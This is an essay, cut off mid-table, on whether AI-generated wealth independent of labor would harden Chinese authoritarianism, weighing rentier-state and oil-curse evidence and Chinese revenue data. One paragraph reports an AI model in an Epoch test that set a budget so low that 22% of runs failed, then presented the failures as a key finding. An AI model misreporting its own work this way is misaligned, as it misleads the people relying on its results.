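# Whether AI wealth that does not depend on labor would harden Chinese authoritarianism

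## How the Chinese Communist Party rules now and what AI could change

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949. Like any government, it depends on the people it rules to produce goods, pay taxes, staff the police and courts, provide information (willingly or not), and mostly obey without an officer standing over them. AI systems and robots could one day do much of this instead. If they also brought the Party a very large income, it would need its population less than any Chinese government ever has. The question is whether its rule would then harden, with more repression, less influence for citizens, or a smaller chance of ever reversing either.

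There are two opposed predictions about how AI wealth would affect Party rule. One is that the Party would rule more harshly, because rulers share money and power with the people they need, and a Party living on AI income would have less reason to bargain. This prediction extends the "resource curse", the claim that oil and other resource wealth can worsen a country's politics, and some writers on AI call the extension the "intelligence curse". The other prediction starts from threat-response theory, the claim that governments repress more when they see a greater challenge to their rule. A very rich and very secure Party would have less to fear, and so less reason to censor and arrest people. Both predictions concern what would follow if such wealth arrived under Party rule, however likely that is.

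### Who holds power and how they keep it

"Party-state" is the usual name for the Party together with the government, courts, army and firms it directs. The Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of senior Party leaders under the general secretary, Xi Jinping, makes the big decisions, although the highest organ of government is formally the National People's Congress, a legislature of nearly 3,000 members. Xi also chairs the commission that commands the army. Provinces and cities have a lot of freedom in how they carry out policy but very little say over who governs them. The economist David Yang notes in *China* (2024) that the center controls appointments all the way down the hierarchy.

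Bodies that check governments elsewhere are also subordinate to the Party in China. *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, reports that Party committees supervise the courts at each level of government and that every legal union belongs to one state-run federation with roughly 300 million members. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organize independently in 2018, the authorities jailed people. The state is also a large owner of businesses, and firms with at least some state ownership hold more than half the capital of all Chinese firms.

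The Party keeps this position through repression and co-optation. Repression uses coercion or restriction, such as censorship, surveillance, arrest and violence, to deter or stop political opposition. Co-optation wins compliance with benefits such as jobs, money, status or a limited voice. The same measure often does both. Yang cites a finding by the economist Jaya Wen that state-owned firms became more likely to hire Uyghur men after outbreaks of ethnic violence. The job benefits someone who might struggle to find another, and the state can take it away if he joins in unrest.

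To explain how the mix has changed, Yang starts with two problems that every autocracy has. The first is commitment. A ruler with unchecked power can promise to reward supporters, leave investors' property alone or redistribute wealth, but nobody can enforce the promise once the danger to the ruler has passed. The second is information. A ruler who bans competitive elections, independent groups and a free press loses the usual ways of finding out what people think, and local officials have little incentive to report this honestly.

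The first form of Communist rule in China, which Yang calls Autocracy 1.0, lasted from 1949 to the late 1970s. The regime made no believable promises and relied on fear. Even a private remark to a relative could bring persecution. People complied, but the leaders were left ignorant because local officials were also afraid and sent good news to their superiors. Yang attributes the famine of 1959–61, which killed an estimated 30 million people, to poor information and misallocated food.

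Under Autocracy 2.0, which took shape over the following decades, the Party still cannot bind itself, so it ties people's gains to its own. Citizens have gained higher incomes, university places through a single national exam, moves from village to city, and property. Nearly 90% of urban residents owned real estate in 2015, and housing made up about two thirds of owners' assets. Business owners got more seats in the National People's Congress after 2002. Officials competed for promotion by raising local economic growth, and those who let protests get out of control were disqualified. Yang thinks the Party deliberately keeps all these prizes scarce. The Party also tolerates some complaint and protest because it learns from them.

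Nearly all of these bargains depend on people being useful. The exam leads to a skilled job, the official earns promotion by making a local economy grow, and a flat holds its value because other people earn enough to buy it. A Party with a large income from machines could keep handing out rewards, but it would no longer get much growth in return.

Autocracy 3.0 is Yang's name for whatever comes next, and he sees two ways it could go. The Party could accept more freedom for the sake of growth, perhaps ending in a real transfer of power to the public. Or it could put security first and drift back toward 1.0 with better technology. He thinks recent trends point to the drift back:

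- Since 2019 sudden regulations have hit digital payments, gaming, private tutoring and ride-hailing.
- An anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012 has caught up more than 4.7 million officials, and loyal implementation of central policy now predicts promotion much better than it used to.
- In surveys between 2004 and 2014 most respondents believed that hard work paid off. In 2023 far fewer did.
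- Technology has cut the cost of coercion, which makes a return to 1.0 more attractive to the leadership.

Yang does not treat the stages as a strict sequence, and elements of 1.0 and 2.0 can exist side by side. A bigger difficulty in applying his scheme to AI wealth is that it has no stage for fast growth without jobs, which AI wealth would bring. In his account, the regime drifts back to coercion because growth slows while people's hopes stay high.

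### What the Party gets from the population

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that governments look after people largely because they need them. It argues that as machines replace people in the roles that gave them influence, societies could gradually lose control of their own institutions, even if no AI system seizes power. The paper analyzes three things that citizens contribute to states.

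Most governments depend on taxing what their citizens earn, so they gain from schooling, skilled work and innovation. If AI produces most of the output, it also produces most of the tax base, and a government can neglect its people without going broke. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their income mainly from rents and so have little need to tax anyone. A rent is income from controlling a scarce asset, beyond what it takes to keep that asset in use. Oil revenue is the standard example.

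A government's reliance on people to serve as police, intelligence officers and soldiers limits it in two ways. If it does too much harm to the population it recruits them from, these forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individuals or whole units can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people for this work.

**The legal system.** People use discretion when they write, interpret and enforce the law. Their discretion matters less in China, where the courts answer to the Party, but it still matters somewhat, because the thousands of judges and clerks who have to apply a rule can apply it slowly or make exceptions.

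The Party also relies on people for production, information and compliance. Production is a more basic need than taxation, because a state that stopped taxing workers would still need them to run the power stations. The Party also needs information, which it lacked in 1959. Compliance is ordinary obedience when nobody is watching. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about democracies, observe that even keeping order and collecting taxes rest more on widespread voluntary compliance than on constant force, and it is hard to see how a country of 1.4 billion people could work otherwise. Unlike with the other contributions, a machine cannot supply compliance in a person's place, but AI can make disobedience easier to spot or make it matter less.

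### How little labor counts as independence

Labor-independent AI wealth is income that AI systems, robots and computing infrastructure produce with little human work. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is a rough measure of how little. Kulveit and colleagues say the US share has been around 60% for over a century. Current estimates for China vary with the method, but most are close to half. A labor share of a quarter would be lower than in any large economy today, and at a twentieth, human work would be a minor part of the economy.

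Workers can still have jobs and earn as much as they do today, or more, when labor's share of national income is low. Set today's national income at 1, and suppose workers receive half of it while owners of capital and the state receive the other half. If total income tripled and the labor share fell to a quarter, workers would get 0.75, half as much again as today, and the other side would get 2.25. If income grew tenfold and the share fell to a twentieth, workers would get 0.5, the same as now, and the other side would get 9.5. But the Party would lose less if workers stopped cooperating. In the tenfold case, a general strike that left the machines running would reduce national income by 5%.

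Much depends on whether the machines would keep running if workers stopped. The labor share measures what workers earn, which can be far less than the damage they could do by stopping work. If the last twentieth includes the technicians who maintain the grid and the data centers, a small number of people could bring nearly everything to a halt. With that caution, these needs would plausibly remain at each level.

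| What the Party needs | Labor share about a half | About a quarter | About a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Most of the workforce | Many workers, mainly in physical jobs | Some specialists |
| Revenue | Wages and household spending are a large part of the tax base | Mostly AI and other capital | Almost wholly AI and other capital |
| Security forces | Human | Human, unless AI replaces them separately | Human, unless AI replaces them separately |
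| Courts and officials | Human | Human, with AI doing much of the paperwork | Anywhere from very few to as many as now |
| Information | What workers, firms and the public know and want | Less about work, as much about discontent | Mainly about discontent |
| Compliance | Active cooperation from nearly everyone | Active cooperation from fewer people | Mostly that people do not interfere |

The security row hardly changes because the state's wage bill is a small share of national income. By an unofficial estimate that ChinaTalk reports, the Chinese government pays the wages of about 50 million people, one in fifteen of the country's roughly 730 million workers. Labor receives about half of national income, so if these employees earned average pay, their wages would total between 3% and 4% of it. State employees earn more than average, so the true figure is somewhat higher. If labor's share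 fell to 5%, China could therefore still employ nearly all of them, including police and teachers, but almost nobody else.

AI could give the Party wealth that does not depend on workers and coercion that does not depend on human enforcers, and either could arrive first. If the wealth came first, the Party could pay its police and soldiers lavishly but would still have to trust them, because they would have relatives among the public and could refuse to shoot. If automated coercion came first, the Party could put down a protest without relying on anyone's willingness to fire, but it would still need hundreds of millions of people to show up and do their jobs properly. The prediction that the Party would rule more harshly is strongest if both arrive.

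Neither is here yet. AI has changed surveillance more than most other kinds of coercion, but China's surveillance still depends on a vast human workforce. Yang reports that localities using facial recognition AI recruit fewer police, and that a larger share of those recruits are educated desk officers who work with the system's output.

### How far the premise holds in late 2026

AI agents can now do some paid digital work from start to finish. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic.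 This was a sixfold rise in under a year, and stronger models have come out since. How long a job takes a person does not predict whether an agent can do it. Agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they cannot do some tasks a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. The paper counts this as failing the task because a person still has to find and fix the rest. One model, running a pilot experiment, set a budget so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing. Epoch did partly automate one job, making basic charts. In November,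 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the employee standard.

These tests cover work at a computer, which is the easy part for AI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick says this standard leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so an AI could score very well on them without being able to take over a profession.

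China's workforce makes the gap wider. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers do physical work, on farms, factory floors, building sites and delivery routes, against 47% in the United States. The method is rough, because it adds the 22% of workers in agriculture to a separate count of blue-collar workers, 53% of the workforce, and takes a figure from the middle of the resulting range. But the estimate would have to be far too high to change the conclusion that AI that does only desk work leaves most Chinese workers in their current jobs.

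Replacing desk workers with AI would reduce the labor share proportionally more than employment, because desk jobs tend to pay better. Suppose the 28% of workers with desk jobs earn twice as much as everyone else. If AI replaced all of them and nothing else changed, the labor share would fall from a half to a little over a quarter, while nearly three quarters of the workforce would still be working. China's labor share could not fall to a twentieth without cheap robots that can do most physical work.

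AI may take longer to replace the state's own desk workers than many others. Bob Chen, an investor who used to do research for the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told ChinaTalk that bureaucrats mostly deal with people, and that the civil service still keeps many records on paper, CDs and floppy disks for security reasons. At the end of 2026, the Party still needs everything in the table's first column. It is hard to say how long that will last, because the test results are changing so fast.

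### What would count as hardening

Hardening means a lasting rise in repression, a fall in citizens' influence over policy, or a lower chance that anyone can reverse either. These three measures do not necessarily change together.

Repression includes restriction as well as violence, so arrest counts can understate it. Yang describes how the messaging platform WeChat can hide a message from its intended recipient without the sender knowing. This is repression even though nobody is jailed. Surveillance that frightens people out of protesting is also repression, even though there is no protest to record.

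Citizens' wishes influence what the Party does, though this is harder to see without national elections. When drivers objected to robotaxis, the state news agency Xinhua at first compared opponents of automation to a sock knitter smashing a knitting machine. ChinaTalk reports that as the frustration continued, state outlets began to treat it as a legitimate problem for the government. Then a Beijing arbitration panel and, in April 2026, a Hangzhou court rejected the argument that an employer can lawfully fire someone just because AI can do the job more cheaply. The worker in Hangzhou won more than 260,000 yuan. But officials choose which rulings to publicize, and higher authorities can decide which cases matter, so the Party can withdraw this influence.

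Reversibility measures whether a later leader or the public could undo what has happened. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this measure because they fear a loss of human influence that becomes "effectively irreversible".

In China's history, the first and third measures did not always move together. Repression was at its worst under Autocracy 1.0, but the Party began to dismantle much of that system at the end of the 1970s. Kulveit and colleagues describe the opposite case. A state largely administered by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. It could also predict unrest and stop it early, so it would rarely need to use visible force. Citizens would lose their say in government and their ability to revolt as a last resort. Mixed cases are also possible, for example when a government arrests the organizers of a protest and then meets the protesters'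 demands.

The prediction that the Party would become gentler is mostly that it would repress people less. This could prove right, with fewer arrests and lighter censorship, even in a country where people no longer had any way to object if the leadership changed its mind.

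## What oil states show about revenue without taxpayers

The best available test of the harsher prediction is the record of governments that already get much of their money from something other than their people's work, most of which sell oil. Political scientists have studied these governments for over fifty years. Most now think that oil money helps autocracies last, but they disagree about how and by how much. There is less evidence that it makes rulers more brutal.

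### From Mahdavy to Ross

Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent to governments elsewhere. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning in 1970, in a study largely about Iran. He meant a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments, as Ross (2001) recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* Hazem Beblawi, who edited *The Rentier State* with Giacomo Luciani in 1987, added that the rent goes directly to the government and that only a few people help produce it, while everyone else distributes or uses it. In his own chapter, Luciani contrasted production states, which have to tax a domestic economy, with allocation states, which hand out money from abroad. On this view, people who pay little or no tax are less likely to demand a say in government.

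Of Beblawi's points, the one that carries over most easily to AI is that few people produce the rent. Ross notes that farm exports don't meet Beblawi's definition because farming employs many people and the money mostly goes to private sellers. A largely automated economy would be more like an oil field, with few people producing the wealth.

Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, grouped the case studies by three ways oil could keep a country authoritarian.

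**The rentier effect.** A government with oil money can keep taxes low and so avoid the bargain that helped produce parliaments in England and France, where monarchs who wanted taxes had to listen to taxpayers. It can also spend more on patronage. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s may have prolonged one-party rule in this way. A government with oil money can also stop independent groups from forming, or set up groups it controls in their place. Scholars disagree about how deliberate this is. Kiren Chaudhry thought that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s destroyed independent civic institutions on purpose, while Ruth First found no consistent policy of doing so toward Libya's business class.

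The link between taxation and representation is the weakest part of the oil-state argument when applied to China. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, objected that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but had never led to pressure for democracy. China, too, taxes its people without giving them competitive elections. If taxation has not given Chinese citizens representation, they cannot lose much of it when the taxes stop. They could still lose the schools, roads and tolerance of private business that a government provides in order to have something to tax.

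Under the **repression effect**, people in oil states may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their government can afford to stop them from getting it. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s paid for a larger army and a special presidential guard. But military spending does not always keep a ruler in power. The shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military and was still overthrown in 1979.

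The modernization effect is that oil can make a country rich without the social changes that usually come with economic growth. Growth usually moves people out of farming, puts them through school and gives them specialized jobs. They get better at organizing, and their skills give them leverage over elites. China has already gone through most of these changes, so it would have a large, educated and mostly urban population when AI wealth arrived. AI could weaken these people's leverage only by making skills they already have less valuable. Oil states offer little evidence about what would happen then, because most of them had oil wealth before they modernized.

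### What Ross measured

Ross tested the claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, with 2,183 yearly observations. The equation, slightly simplified, was:

Regime(t) = a + b₁·Oil(t−5) + b₂·Minerals(t−5) + b₃·log Income(t−5) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·Regime(t−5) + year effects

Regime is a score from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Oil is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and Minerals is the same measure for ores and metals. Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks the long-industrialized, mostly Western countries. Because the equation includes the country's score from five years earlier, it mainly predicts changes in that score.

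The estimate of b₁ was −0.0346, so each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 lower five years later. For a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, the total is about 1.5 points. Oil also raises income, which raises the score, so the net effect depends on how rich the country already was. In a country of 20 million people earning $800 a head, a new field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93. At $8,000 a head, it would lower the score by 0.16. China is now richer than that, so if this pattern applied to AI income, the effect on its score would be small. China's score also could not fall far, because it has long stood at −7 on the underlying index, which runs from −10 to 10, and that is equivalent to 1.5 on Ross's scale of 0 to 10.

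The result held outside the Middle East but was weaker. When Ross added markers for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, the oil estimate fell to −0.021. When he replaced the Middle East marker with one for the Arabian Peninsula, it fell to −0.014 but remained statistically significant. So more than half of the apparent effect of oil could come from the history of one region. Ross adds in a footnote that the oil effect was not statistically significant in a fixed-effects version, which compares each country only with itself over time.

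Ross tested each channel by adding a measure of it to the equation and checking whether the oil estimate shrank, as it should if oil works through that channel. Reliance on personal and corporate taxes accounted for 17% of the estimate, government consumption for 7% and military spending for 6%. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers. Industrial and service jobs were associated with democracy, as modernization theory predicts, but the evidence that oil reduced such jobs was weak, and schooling and urbanization made no measurable difference. Ross calls these tests suggestive. Most of the oil effect remained unexplained, so it is hard to know whether AI income would share whatever property of oil is responsible.

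### The long-run challenge

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that this kind of comparison between countries cannot establish a cause. Causes that go back centuries might have left a country with both bad institutions and little industry besides oil. Oil and autocracy would then appear together even if oil had no effect. They collected data back to 1800 and examined how democracy changed within each country as its resource income rose and fell. In a sample of 163 countries, the estimated effect of oil income on democracy was slightly positive. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. Resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in eight and more in 19, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

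Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. One of their objections was that measuring oil's effect requires comparing oil states with other states, and that following oil states alone for longer doesn't do this. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states became much more so.

Their other objection was about dates. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918 (in 2007 dollars), and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profit. Then governments renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets, most of all between 1973 and 1976. By an estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits went from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil strengthens autocrats because it gives them money, the effect should appear only after that,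 and it does. These are the yearly chances that a country would become democratic:

| Definition of an oil producer | Period | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 of oil per person | 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| Over $100 of oil per person | 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 of oil per person | 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| Over $500 of oil per person | 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

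Over 22 years, a steady 3.51% yearly chance of a transition adds up to a 54% chance of at least one, while a steady 0.74% yearly chance adds up to 15%.

These are raw rates, and the estimates with controls are more modest. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model with a break that let oil's effect differ before and after a given year. When they also gave the effect five years to develop and dropped an assumption they thought the data contradicted, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. The estimate is not very precise, since it changes this much with the choice of year. They also estimate that oil explains only 3% to 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores within the affected countries, and they say they cannot prove that the nationalizations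 were the cause.

Later work mostly supports their finding. Lall (2017) used multiple imputation to fill gaps in the data with statistical estimates, and also found that oil hurt democracy only after the nationalizations. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 earlier studies and found a nontrivial negative association between oil and democracy that varied a lot between regions and kinds of institutions. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, compared countries after their peak oil discoveries with an estimate of how each would have developed otherwise, and found democracy 8% lower on average. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports that 15 years after a country's oil production peaked, its democracy score had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend, mainly in countries that peaked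 after 1980.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, makes a good case that the remaining bias understates the link between oil and dictatorship. Companies avoid drilling in unstable dictatorships, so if oil had no political effect, these countries should have less of it than democracies do. He adds that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2008.

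According to the same review, petroleum is the only resource that studies have consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the theory to AI. Ross's 2001 estimates showed a similar effect for other minerals, but that result has not held up as well. If resource rents in general had this effect, copper rents should have it too. Copper rents may just be too small, or governments may capture less of them, but Ross says nobody has carefully tested the explanations for why resources differ.

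### Democratization, survival and brutality

"Oil strengthens autocracy" can mean that a country fails to become democratic, that a particular ruling group stays in power, or that the government treats its opponents more harshly. Most of the studies above measure democratization. The other two matter at least as much for China, and the evidence on them differs from the evidence on democratization.

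Autocracies often give way to other autocracies, as when officers overthrow a monarch and set up a military government. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, counted these changes separately from transitions to democracy. Once they allowed for lasting differences between countries, more oil income made a takeover by a rival autocratic group less likely, but it did not make democratization less likely. The version published in 2015 adds that oil income raises military spending in dictatorships, which may deter coups. The finding on democratization is hard to reconcile with Andersen and Ross, who also allowed for lasting differences between countries but did find an effect on democracy after 1980. The two teams measured regimes differently, and transitions to democracy are rare enough that such choices can determine the result. Both results imply that oil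 helps an autocratic regime stay in power, but they differ on whether it protects the regime from rival autocrats or from democratization.

If Wright and colleagues are right, AI wealth might do more to protect the Party from generals than from the public. This protection would count as hardening only if it made the system harder to reverse or led to more repression, because a leadership safe from coups could rule in many different ways.

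There is less evidence on repression itself, and it is more mixed in kind. Governments with access to oil revenue are more likely to violate personal integrity rights on a wide scale, by killing, torturing, imprisoning or abducting people for political reasons. This may be because a government that lives on oil loses much less income when it harms its citizens or drives them abroad than one that lives on their production. Research that Ross reviews also links oil to less media freedom.

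Oil money might also make repression work better. A ruler with enough of it to ignore criticism at home and abroad can keep up the violence for longer, and protesters who expect that may give up. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) describes a growing consensus that would fit this: oil-rich autocrats often face violent challenges but seem to suppress other pressure for political change easily.

The violent challenges complicate the comparison with AI. Oil is especially likely to help trigger armed conflict when it lies in the territory of a marginalized ethnic group, so some of the repression in oil states is probably a response to fighting over the oil. A government has much more choice about where to put a data center. On the other hand, if repression becomes a more reliable way to end protests, a ruler has a stronger reason to use it when protests start. It remains unclear how often protests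 would start under a very rich Party.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the rentier argument to AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think states look after people largely because states need them, and they say the same of companies. People provide a return through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power through votes or revolt. To get productive citizens, a government pays for schools, keeps the courts fair enough for business, and tolerates a fairly free flow of information. On this account, many political freedoms are partly a side effect of wanting a productive population.

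AI would first remove the return that governments get from investing in their people. Drago and Laine expect companies to begin by hiring fewer junior staff, then to lay people off from the bottom up, until some firms have only top executives left, or no one at all. Income would shift from workers to the owners of AI, computing equipment, land and energy, and governments would tax those owners instead of wages. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate tax share rose toward those oil shares, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

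After that, money spent on people would no longer pay for itself. Drago and Laine argue that the incentive to fund schools would disappear even though people would still want human teachers. A state that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could also fall behind states that let the companies reinvest. People without wages would also lose their influence as consumers, and much of the economy could end up serving the goals of states, companies and a few rich owners.

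"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that AI wealth will have worse effects than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even a rentier state has a long-term reason to develop other industries, and it needs people to run its oil fields, ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could take over those jobs too. To prevent this, the paper proposes spreading AI tools that make ordinary people more useful, strengthening democratic institutions, and making society more resistant to AI catastrophes without centralizing control.

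The argument is strong on neglect but much less developed on repression. A government that earns nothing from its people has less reason to educate them, but not necessarily any reason to arrest them. Even neglect varies among oil states with similar rents per person. Research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine cite, shows that some of these states built good public services while others let their people stay poor. They argue that autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

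Under that explanation, an autocracy like China's would still have a reason to buy people off after it stopped earning an economic return from them, as long as they could threaten the regime. Drago and Laine answer that a government could later take back such concessions, that AI would let it spot nearly every threat early, and that cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless. They conclude that autocracies with labor-replacing AI will succumb. But evidence about oil revenue cannot support the claims about surveillance and drones, which concern automated coercion. Without those claims, the theory predicts that the government would have less use for its people, though it may still fear them.

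### Norway and the order of events

In 1995 fuel exports were 13.5% of Norway's GDP and 15% of Syria's, yet Norway is among the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with a competent civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that monitored these institutions. It put much of the oil money into a public fund that Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per citizen.

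*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a formal model to show why it matters whether limits on a ruler's power come before resource money. In the model, what citizens can get from a ruler depends on how much he needs their support, whether as money, votes or military help, and on whether they can credibly withdraw it, that is, without ending up worse off than if they cooperated. A ruler accepts limits on his power when he has to offer them in exchange for support, and resource money reduces his need for it. If the limits are already firmly in place when the money arrives, he still answers to a broad group of citizens and has to spend it in ways that suit them. If they aren't, he no longer has a reason to create them, so the model predicts that bad institutions will persist. Wiens concludes that simply calling on such governments to reform is unlikely to work,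 and he would instead try to reduce their reliance on the revenue.

Masi and Ricciuti's results fit this, since countries that were already quite democratic mostly escaped the damage. But some other studies find that oil stabilizes democracies, others find no effect, and a few find that it stabilizes only rich democracies with strong institutions. The meta-analysis in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* suggests that a country's broader economic and political institutions matter more than whether it was a democracy beforehand. That could be slightly better news for China, which has a far more capable bureaucracy than most oil states had when oil money arrived. In Wiens's model, though, citizens need institutions that can stop the ruler, not just capable ones. A capable bureaucracy that answers only to the ruler may make matters worse.

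Norway is also an easier test than AI would be. Oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, and nearly all Norwegian workers are outside the oil industry. They run the hospitals, serve in the army and could bring the country to a halt with a strike. Norway has shown that good institutions can handle a large windfall while the government still needs its citizens, but no country has tested whether those institutions would last if the government no longer needed them to work, fight or pay taxes.

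### A state that is already autocratic

Much of this research asks whether oil stops countries from becoming democratic. In China, a similar effect from AI wealth would lower a chance of democratization that is probably already low. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 1% a year. If AI wealth cut it in the same proportion as in Andersen and Ross's raw figures for major oil producers, it would fall to about 0.2% a year, and the chance over thirty years would fall from 26% to about 6%. If Wright and colleagues are right that oil doesn't affect democratization, the chance might not change at all.

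This hardening would also be easy to miss. The oil effect became visible because many other autocracies democratized in the 1980s and 1990s while most oil states didn't. When few countries are democratizing, it would be hard to tell whether the Party had become immune to democratic change or had just never faced any. The theory is much less clear about whether daily life would get worse for people already under authoritarian rule. Wiens's model predicts that the lack of limits on a ruler will last, but what he does with that freedom is partly up to him.

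This reasoning isn't specific to China. Ross's equation treats countries alike apart from their region, religion, wealth and history, and Drago and Laine are writing about states and companies everywhere. An American or Norwegian government living on AI income would have the same reason to lose interest in its citizens. But Norwegians who were no longer needed would still have votes, courts and a free press, for as long as those lasted. Chinese citizens have much weaker formal protections, so more of their influence comes from being useful, and they would lose that part of it. The same is true of people in Vietnam, Russia or any other autocracy that gained this kind of wealth.

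Before the nationalizations of the 1970s, many autocracies had oil, but foreign companies kept most of the profit, and the oil did little to keep their rulers in power. AI income that stayed with private owners or went abroad might do as little for the Party.

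## Who would collect AI income in China

AI could make China very rich without making the Party much richer, so the harsher prediction depends partly on whether the Party could collect that wealth. About half of the Chinese government's revenue comes from people's wages and spending, and it would lose much of that if machines did most of the work.

### What the government lives on now

The Chinese government divides its money among a general budget for taxes and fees, a set of funds financed mainly by land sales, a small budget for profits from state firms, and the social insurance funds, which pay for pensions and medical care. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) gives the totals. A broker's note, *2025年财政收入小幅下降* ("Fiscal revenue fell slightly in 2025"; Hao, 2026), lists the national receipts from each large tax. Total revenue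 in 2025, excluding borrowing and transfers between budgets, was 37.3 trillion yuan, or 27% of GDP, which the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) put at 140.2 trillion yuan.

| Source of revenue, 2025 | Trillion yuan | Share of total | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social insurance contributions | 9.12 | 24% | Wages |
| Personal income tax | 1.62 | 4% | Wages, and some investment income |
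| Value-added tax (VAT) on domestic sales | 6.89 | 18% | Household spending |
| Consumption tax, plus VAT and consumption tax on imports, minus export rebates | 1.38 | 4% | Household spending |
| Corporate income tax | 4.13 | 11% | Profits |
| Profits from state firms | 0.85 | 2% | Profits |
| Land sales | 4.15 | 11% | Demand for buildings, especially homes |
| Other taxes, fees and funds | 9.20 | 25% | Mixed |

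Roughly 29% of revenue depends directly on wages, 22% on spending and 49% on neither, but these categories overlap. Personal income tax rose by 11.5% in 2025, which the ministry attributes more to share sales and dividends than to higher earnings. Firms pay VAT at each stage of production, but they deduct the VAT on their inputs and exporters get theirs back, so most of the cost falls on final buyers in China, of whom households are the largest group. Land sales fall under "neither", but what developers pay for land depends on what they expect families to pay for flats.

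Land is also the nearest thing to oil that the Chinese state has had. *Wang Xiaolu's alternative tally of who gets China's national income* explains that only local governments can turn farmland into urban building land. They compensate the village, then sell the right to use the land at a monopoly price, which can be hundreds of times what they paid. These sales brought in 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021, or 29% of government revenue by Wang's count, excluding social insurance. By 2025, annual revenue from them had fallen by more than half. The Party monopolized the asset that funded a large part of local government, but the income still depended on millions of families earning enough to buy a home in a city.

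More recent figures show no shift from wages to profits. In the first half of 2026, personal income tax revenue grew by 13.1%, VAT revenue by 6% and corporate income tax revenue by 3.9% (Ministry of Finance, 2026).

### If output doubled and labor's share fell by four fifths

The Penn World Table, an academic database, estimates labor's share of Chinese GDP at 56.1% in 2023. FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices for China* (2026) shows the same value for every year since 2021, so the 2023 figure is probably carried over from an earlier year. It is also higher than most other estimates. If labor's share fell by four fifths from this level, it would be 11.2%.

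If output doubled at the same time, total wages would fall 60%, from 78.7 trillion yuan to 31.5 trillion. The percentage drop would be the same whatever labor's initial share, because workers would receive a fifth of their original share of twice the output, which is 40% of their original wages. All other income, most of it the return on capital, would roughly quadruple, from 61.5 trillion to 248.9 trillion.

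To see what this would do to revenue, suppose that:

- prices and the rates of every tax and contribution stay as they were in 2025;
- social insurance contributions and personal income tax fall in line with wages;
- household spending and land sales fall in line with wages too, because few people own shares in AI firms and the government pays no new benefits;
- corporate income tax and the profits handed over by state firms rise in line with non-wage income;
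- everything else brings in the same number of yuan as before.

| Trillion yuan | 2025 | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions and personal income tax | 10.7 | 4.3 | −6.4 |
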